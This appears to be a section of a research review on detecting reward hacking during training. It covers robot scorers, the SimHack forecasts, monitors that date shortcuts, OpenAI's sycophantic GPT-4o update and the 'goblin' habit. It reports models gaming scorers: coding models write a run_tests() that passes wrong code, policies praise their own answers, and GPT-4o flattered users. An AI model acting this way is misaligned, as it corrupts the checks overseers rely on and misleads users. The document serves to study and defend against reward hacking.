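In robotics, an obvious shared weakness is judging contact. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) found that vision-language models judged success very well when it depended on an object visibly moving, but did little better than guessing when it depended on contact. On assembly tasks with a lot of contact, no model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) exceeded 0.60, compared with 0.50 for guessing. If a scorer can't tell whether a plug is fully in its socket, a critic working from the same images probably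 can't either.

The *FailBench* models tended to answer "success" when the evidence was unclear, while GPT-4V and the models in *RoboGaze* reported faults that weren't there. The wording of the question may explain part of the difference, since the critics had instructions to look for problems. Rewording a scorer's question to turn the scorer into a critic may therefore produce more complaints without better judgements.

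Training data is another likely cause. Tian and colleagues argue that scorers overrate bad robot behaviour because they were trained on too few examples of it. Most robots learn by imitating successful demonstrations, so researchers often filter out failed attempts or never release them. A critic trained on the same data would also lack examples of failure.

A policy's own failures can help train a critic to judge it. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic that picks which of two images shows more progress and gives no written finding. On eight simulated kitchen tasks, Gemini 3 chose correctly 54.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. A much smaller model reached 93.6% after the team fine-tuned it on pairs of successful and failed rollouts with the same starting conditions. A version trained only on successes did well overall,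 but its accuracy was 26% lower on pairs that compared a success with a failure.

In *FailBench*, by contrast, models fine-tuned to detect robot failures generally did worse than general-purpose ones. The two results may be compatible, because Sudhakar and colleagues trained their critic on the particular policy it had to judge, whereas the *FailBench* models faced robots and tasks from many sources. If that explains the difference, a specialised critic will need new examples whenever training changes how the policy fails.

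A team can also give the critic evidence that the scorer doesn't have. Guan and colleagues suggest depth maps for judging distances and collisions, and sound or the robot's own sensors for judging contact. For instance, a force reading from the gripper could show whether it is holding an object that it appears to hold in the image.

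## Which signals came early enough to act on

A signal is useful only if someone can still act on it. The four points that matter are the time before training, the onset of gaming, the first measurable harm to the real task, and the end of the run. A signal's lead time is the number of training steps between its first appearance and the first measurable harm. A drop in a held-out measure has a lead time of zero because the drop is itself the harm being measured.

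The team also has to check in time. If a warning appears 15 steps before the harm, a team that checks every 25 steps, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, has only a 60% chance of checking after the warning appears and before the harm.

The table lists published cases roughly in the order in which the signal became available.

| Case and signal | When it appeared | What it cost | What the team did | Did it work? |
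|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer task: scores of the starting policy's failures | Before training | 120 to 512 rollouts, against 5,040 for a training run | Reset unnamed objects in the frames before scoring | Yes, wrong-drawer failures ended at 16% instead of 25% |
| FetchReach arm: depth test of the scorer | Before training | Scoring images of chosen gripper positions | Added a second camera view | Partly, success rose from 7% to 41% |
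| Demo2Reward: rewards for unfinished clips | Available before training | A few demonstrations | Rewrote the scorer's instruction | Yes, success rose by up to 40% |
| Maths model trained on one problem: answer length | Mostly within 20 of 58 steps; lead time not reported | Almost nothing | Continued training | No repair; accuracy fell from 65.0% to 48.4% |
| Medical rubrics, weak scorer: panel reward and self-internalization gap | Both peaked at step 250 of 475; HealthBench peaked at step 200 | Three judges for the panel, none for the gap | Finished the run | Not used to stop |
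| Planted biases in CHERRL: detection agent | Estimates within 16 steps of onset in five runs, 82 steps late in one | About 5 cents per log | Analysed finished logs | Not tried during training |
| Policy that wrote only opening lines: length and KL divergence | During the collapse; lead time not reported | Almost nothing | Trained new judges on empty openers | Yes, the smaller judge accepted at most 2.9% |
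| AdvancedIF: self-praise in answers | Early in the project; step not reported | Reading answers | Added two criteria and retrained the verifier | Yes, in the team's experiments |
| Gripper in front of the camera: human viewing | Not reported | Watching clips | Added lines that showed depth | Yes, for this trick |
| Long GSM8K run: held-out accuracy | Long after accuracy levelled off | Known answers | Gave the evaluator answers to 10% of problems | Yes, accuracy stayed stable |
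| *NetHack* agent: human viewing | After training | Watching the agent | Stopped counting hallucinated successes | Yes, with fewer successes |
| Image generator: lost variety | Measured after training | 100 images for each of 85 prompts | Added a reward for variety | Partly, the Vendi score was 3.61 instead of 2.82, but 5.14 before training |
| Image generator: malformed bodies | After training | About 200 labelled images | Added a scorer for artifacts | Yes, realism ratings improved |

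The tests before training needed few resources, and all three led to a repair. But each checked for a particular fault, such as poor depth perception. By the time people found a trick nobody had anticipated, like the *NetHack* agent's, the policy had already learned it.

### Evidence that teams logged early and read late

Several of these signals were available long before anyone used them. Luo and colleagues had the starting policy's rollouts before they trained on Robometer, but they made the prediction for both drawer layouts only after training.

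In the second layout, wrong-drawer failures had already risen at the first test during training, but the team had decided beforehand to judge the final policies rather than use earlier tests to choose when to stop. That is sensible in an experiment, where stopping early would hide how much harm a full run does. It also means that published curves show when a team could have acted, but seldom show that anyone did. Gentler optimisation would only have slowed the damage, because these failures grew with KL divergence at every checkpoint.

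A peak is harder to identify during training than on a finished plot. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak scorer, the self-internalization gap was highest at step 250, but nobody could have known then that it would not rise further. If the team stopped after three checks in a row without a new high, and no earlier pause triggered the rule, it would end the run at step 325 and go back to the policy saved at step 250. The full run took 16 graphics processors (GPUs) about a day and a half, or roughly 576 GPU-hours. Stopping 150 steps early would have saved about 180 of them. Mahmoud and colleagues report tiny losses for stopping at the gap's peak, but those figures apply only if the team already knows where the peak is.

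Even the peak came a little late, about 50 steps after the HealthBench peak, although the team ran HealthBench only every 50 steps. The exploitation rate was an earlier hint, because it started roughly twice as high with the weak scorer as with the strong one. A team with a comparison run could have noticed the difference at the first check.

The detection agent in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* read complete logs, so it could see what the policy's answers eventually became and work backwards to the start of the change. A live monitor can't do this. An error of 16 steps in such an estimate therefore measures how accurately the agent dated the change in hindsight, not how early it could have given a warning. At step 116 of the "empower" run, a live agent would have had only the first few signs of the shortcut to go on.

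In five of the six runs, the shortcut became at least 40% more common within about 100 steps of onset, so there wouldn't have been much time to gather more evidence.

### Forecasting the onset from smaller runs

A team that knew roughly when gaming would take over could act before it caused harm. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to forecast this for language models that learn to write code. The reward came from a program that checked the code, so the results concern coding tasks, not learned visual scorers.

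Onset here means the first step at which at least half of the rollouts exploit a loophole. In the main set of experiments, the instructions mention a function called run_tests() without showing it. A model can write its own version that approves any solution and earn full reward for a wrong one. In another set, it can earn full reward by memorising the examples in the question.

The simulator doesn't contain a language model. For each of 992 programming problems, it stores the probabilities of three outcomes: a correct solution, a hack and anything else. A simulated training step works like this:

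1. Pick the problems that the planned run would use at this step.
2. Draw outcomes for each one at random from its current probabilities.
3. Compare each outcome's reward with the average for the same problem.
4. Update the probabilities for all the problems, including those not picked.

The update acts on log-odds. If Δ is the amount by which training has changed the log-odds of a hack relative to "anything else" on one problem, then, leaving out a smoothing term,

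new Δ = (1 + ηA)Δ + ηb

η follows the learning rate, A strengthens or weakens the change so far, and b carries over the effect of outcomes from other problems. A and b depend on the outcomes drawn in step 2, through numbers fitted to real training runs. If a model hacks a problem in 1% of attempts and fails honestly in the rest, the log-odds of a hack start at −4.6, so Δ has to reach 4.6 before hacks make up half of its attempts.

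A rare hack can spread quickly because training compares rewards among attempts at the same problem. If one attempt in 16 is a hack and the other 15 fail, the hack's reward is 3.9 standard deviations above the average. If seven of the other attempts are honest solutions that also earn full reward, the hack's reward is only one standard deviation above the average. Hacking is therefore reinforced most strongly on problems the model can't yet solve.

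Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, all using the same training plan with only random variation between them. They then simulated eight plans for a 4-billion-parameter model, 100 times each, and compared these forecasts with real runs. The plans differed in the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of attempts per problem.

| Method | Average error in the median onset | Rank correlation across plans |
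|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same plan | 23.5% | 0.67 |

The simulation could beat real runs because the onset varies a lot between runs of the same plan, so the median of five runs is a noisy guide to the next five. Both methods had an error of exactly zero on one of the eight plans, probably because its runs never reached the threshold. Without that plan, the average errors are 12.9% for the simulation and 26.9% for the real runs.

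The median onset is too late a stopping point, because half of all runs reach onset before it. The team also tested forecasts of the step by which one run in five would have reached onset, counting overestimates four times as heavily as underestimates. SimHack's average loss was 7.9%, barely better than the 8.3% for five real runs.

The clearest practical result came from changing the order of the problems. Deng and colleagues designed several orders by hand, used SimHack to choose four, and tested those in real training runs. Hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders: random, easiest first, most often hacked first, and least often hacked first. The models also produced 4.7% more honest, correct solutions before hacking began. Training on the easiest problems first led to relatively early hacking, perhaps because it leaves the hard problems, where few honest solutions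 compete with hacks, until the end. Hacking also tended to begin earlier when models made more attempts per problem.

The abstract reports "96.6% longer without hacking", but hacks can make up almost half of all rollouts before the run reaches this onset. CHERRL used lower thresholds for shortcut prevalence, between 15% and 30%. A team that wanted to stop at the first few hacks would need a different forecast.

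The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for a single run of the larger model, so the method saves computing time when a team wants to compare many plans. The 133 GPU-hours don't include measuring the larger model's starting behaviour, which took about a million attempts (1,024 per problem), around 17 times as many as an average training run in the study. These attempts need no training updates, and the team can reuse them for every plan that starts from the same model.

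SimHack also depends on a detector that can label every rollout as a hack or not. For a visual scorer, that would require something like the simulator's record of which drawer opened. The problems SimHack simulates must come from the same collection it was fitted to. It can forecast when a known trick will take over, but it can't discover a new one.

### A warning before launch that OpenAI overruled

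In the best-documented case from a deployed system, the data was available and the checks were done on time. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI published two accounts of the GPT‑4o update. The shorter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had relied too heavily on short-term feedback. The longer, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the update passed review.

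The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the votes probably favoured agreeable answers.

Before launch, the update did well on most of OpenAI's offline tests, which cover personality and skills such as mathematics and coding. A small share of users then tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, and seemed to like it. None of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time.

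OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model. Some reported that this one "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on these impressions alone, and it launched the update because users in the trial had responded well.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because it partly measured the training reward again. OpenAI's A/B tests look at votes, preferences between answers and patterns of use, and OpenAI had also used votes to train the update. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, they will do so in the test too. The expert testers were a more independent check, but they gave a vague warning, while the A/B test gave a numerical result.

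OpenAI began the release on Thursday, 24 April, and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night, the company tried to reduce the unintended behavior by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

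Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and could block a launch over behaviour even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and users' long-term satisfaction, and to let volunteers try some updates early.

### The goblins of 2026

A year later, OpenAI described a much less serious problem that took far longer to solve. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that its models had developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Staff first measured the habit in November 2025, while investigating user complaints that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed the creatures asked the investigators to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch, but the increase did not seem alarming, and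 OpenAI did not find the cause at the time.

The habit grew with GPT-5.4. This time, staff noticed that ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate in other responses. They then compared answers to the same training tasks that did and didn't mention the creatures. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers that mentioned them higher in 76.2% of the datasets they examined.

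Under the tilt rule, a habit with that advantage should spread. The habit also spread to answers written without the Nerdy instructions, and OpenAI suggests that later training on the model's own answers reinforced it. In March 2026, the company retired the personality. It also removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. When employees tested that model as a coding assistant, they noticed the goblins at once and had to add an instruction to suppress them.

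In this case, the signal came months before the fix, and researchers found the cause by comparing outputs from training. Counting one word was enough to show that something had changed. It took longer to decide that the change mattered and to trace it to one of many rewards.

### What a false alarm costs

Investigating every odd word would be expensive, so a team has to weigh the cost of a false alarm against that of stopping late. Suppose an alarm leaves a probability p that the policy is really gaming its scorer. Discarding a healthy run costs F, and letting a gaming run continue costs L. Discarding the run is worthwhile if

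p > F / (F + L)

In a hypothetical example, a team trains 100 policies for 600 GPU-hours each, and 20 of them game the scorer. A monitor checked after 400 GPU-hours flags 18 of those 20 and 24 of the 80 healthy ones. Discarding a healthy run wastes the 400 GPU-hours already spent, while continuing a gaming run wastes the remaining 200. The team can also pause a flagged run and have someone read its outputs, which takes the equivalent of 20 GPU-hours.

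| Response to an alarm | Calculation | Hours lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 20 × 200 | 4,000 |
| Discard the run | 24 × 400 + 2 × 200 | 10,000 |
| Pause and read the outputs | 42 × 20 + 2 × 200 | 1,240 |

Only 18 of the 42 alarms are real, so p is 43%. That is below the 67% needed to justify discarding a run, but well above the 10% at which a 20-hour pause saves as much time as it takes, on average. The last row assumes that the reader always reaches the right verdict. If the reader misses a third of the real cases, the loss rises to 2,440 hours, which is still less than the loss from ignoring the alarms.

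Stopping is worthwhile at a lower probability if a gaming policy would reach the public. If L is equivalent to 10,000 hours instead of 200, the threshold is about 4%. A vague impression from a few expert testers could therefore justify delaying a launch even if it was too weak to justify abandoning an experiment.

A more sensitive monitor usually gives more lead time but also more false alarms. In CHERRL's self-praise run on VerInstruct, the two simpler monitors, which judged each step separately, placed the onset 146 and 188 steps before the reference onset. On HealthBench, Claude Code running Claude Haiku was 302 steps early. A team that stopped training there would have lost those steps, even though the shortcut was not yet common.

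But an early alarm can be correct. The monitor that was 188 steps early flagged self-evaluation as the problem, so it may have detected the first examples of the real shortcut. A sensible response to such an alarm is to continue training and count the suspected behaviour at every later check.

Saved checkpoints make it safer to wait, because the team can return to a policy from before the problem began and lose only computing time. They help less once a policy's outputs have entered another model's training data, as the goblins did, because the team then has to find and remove those outputs too.
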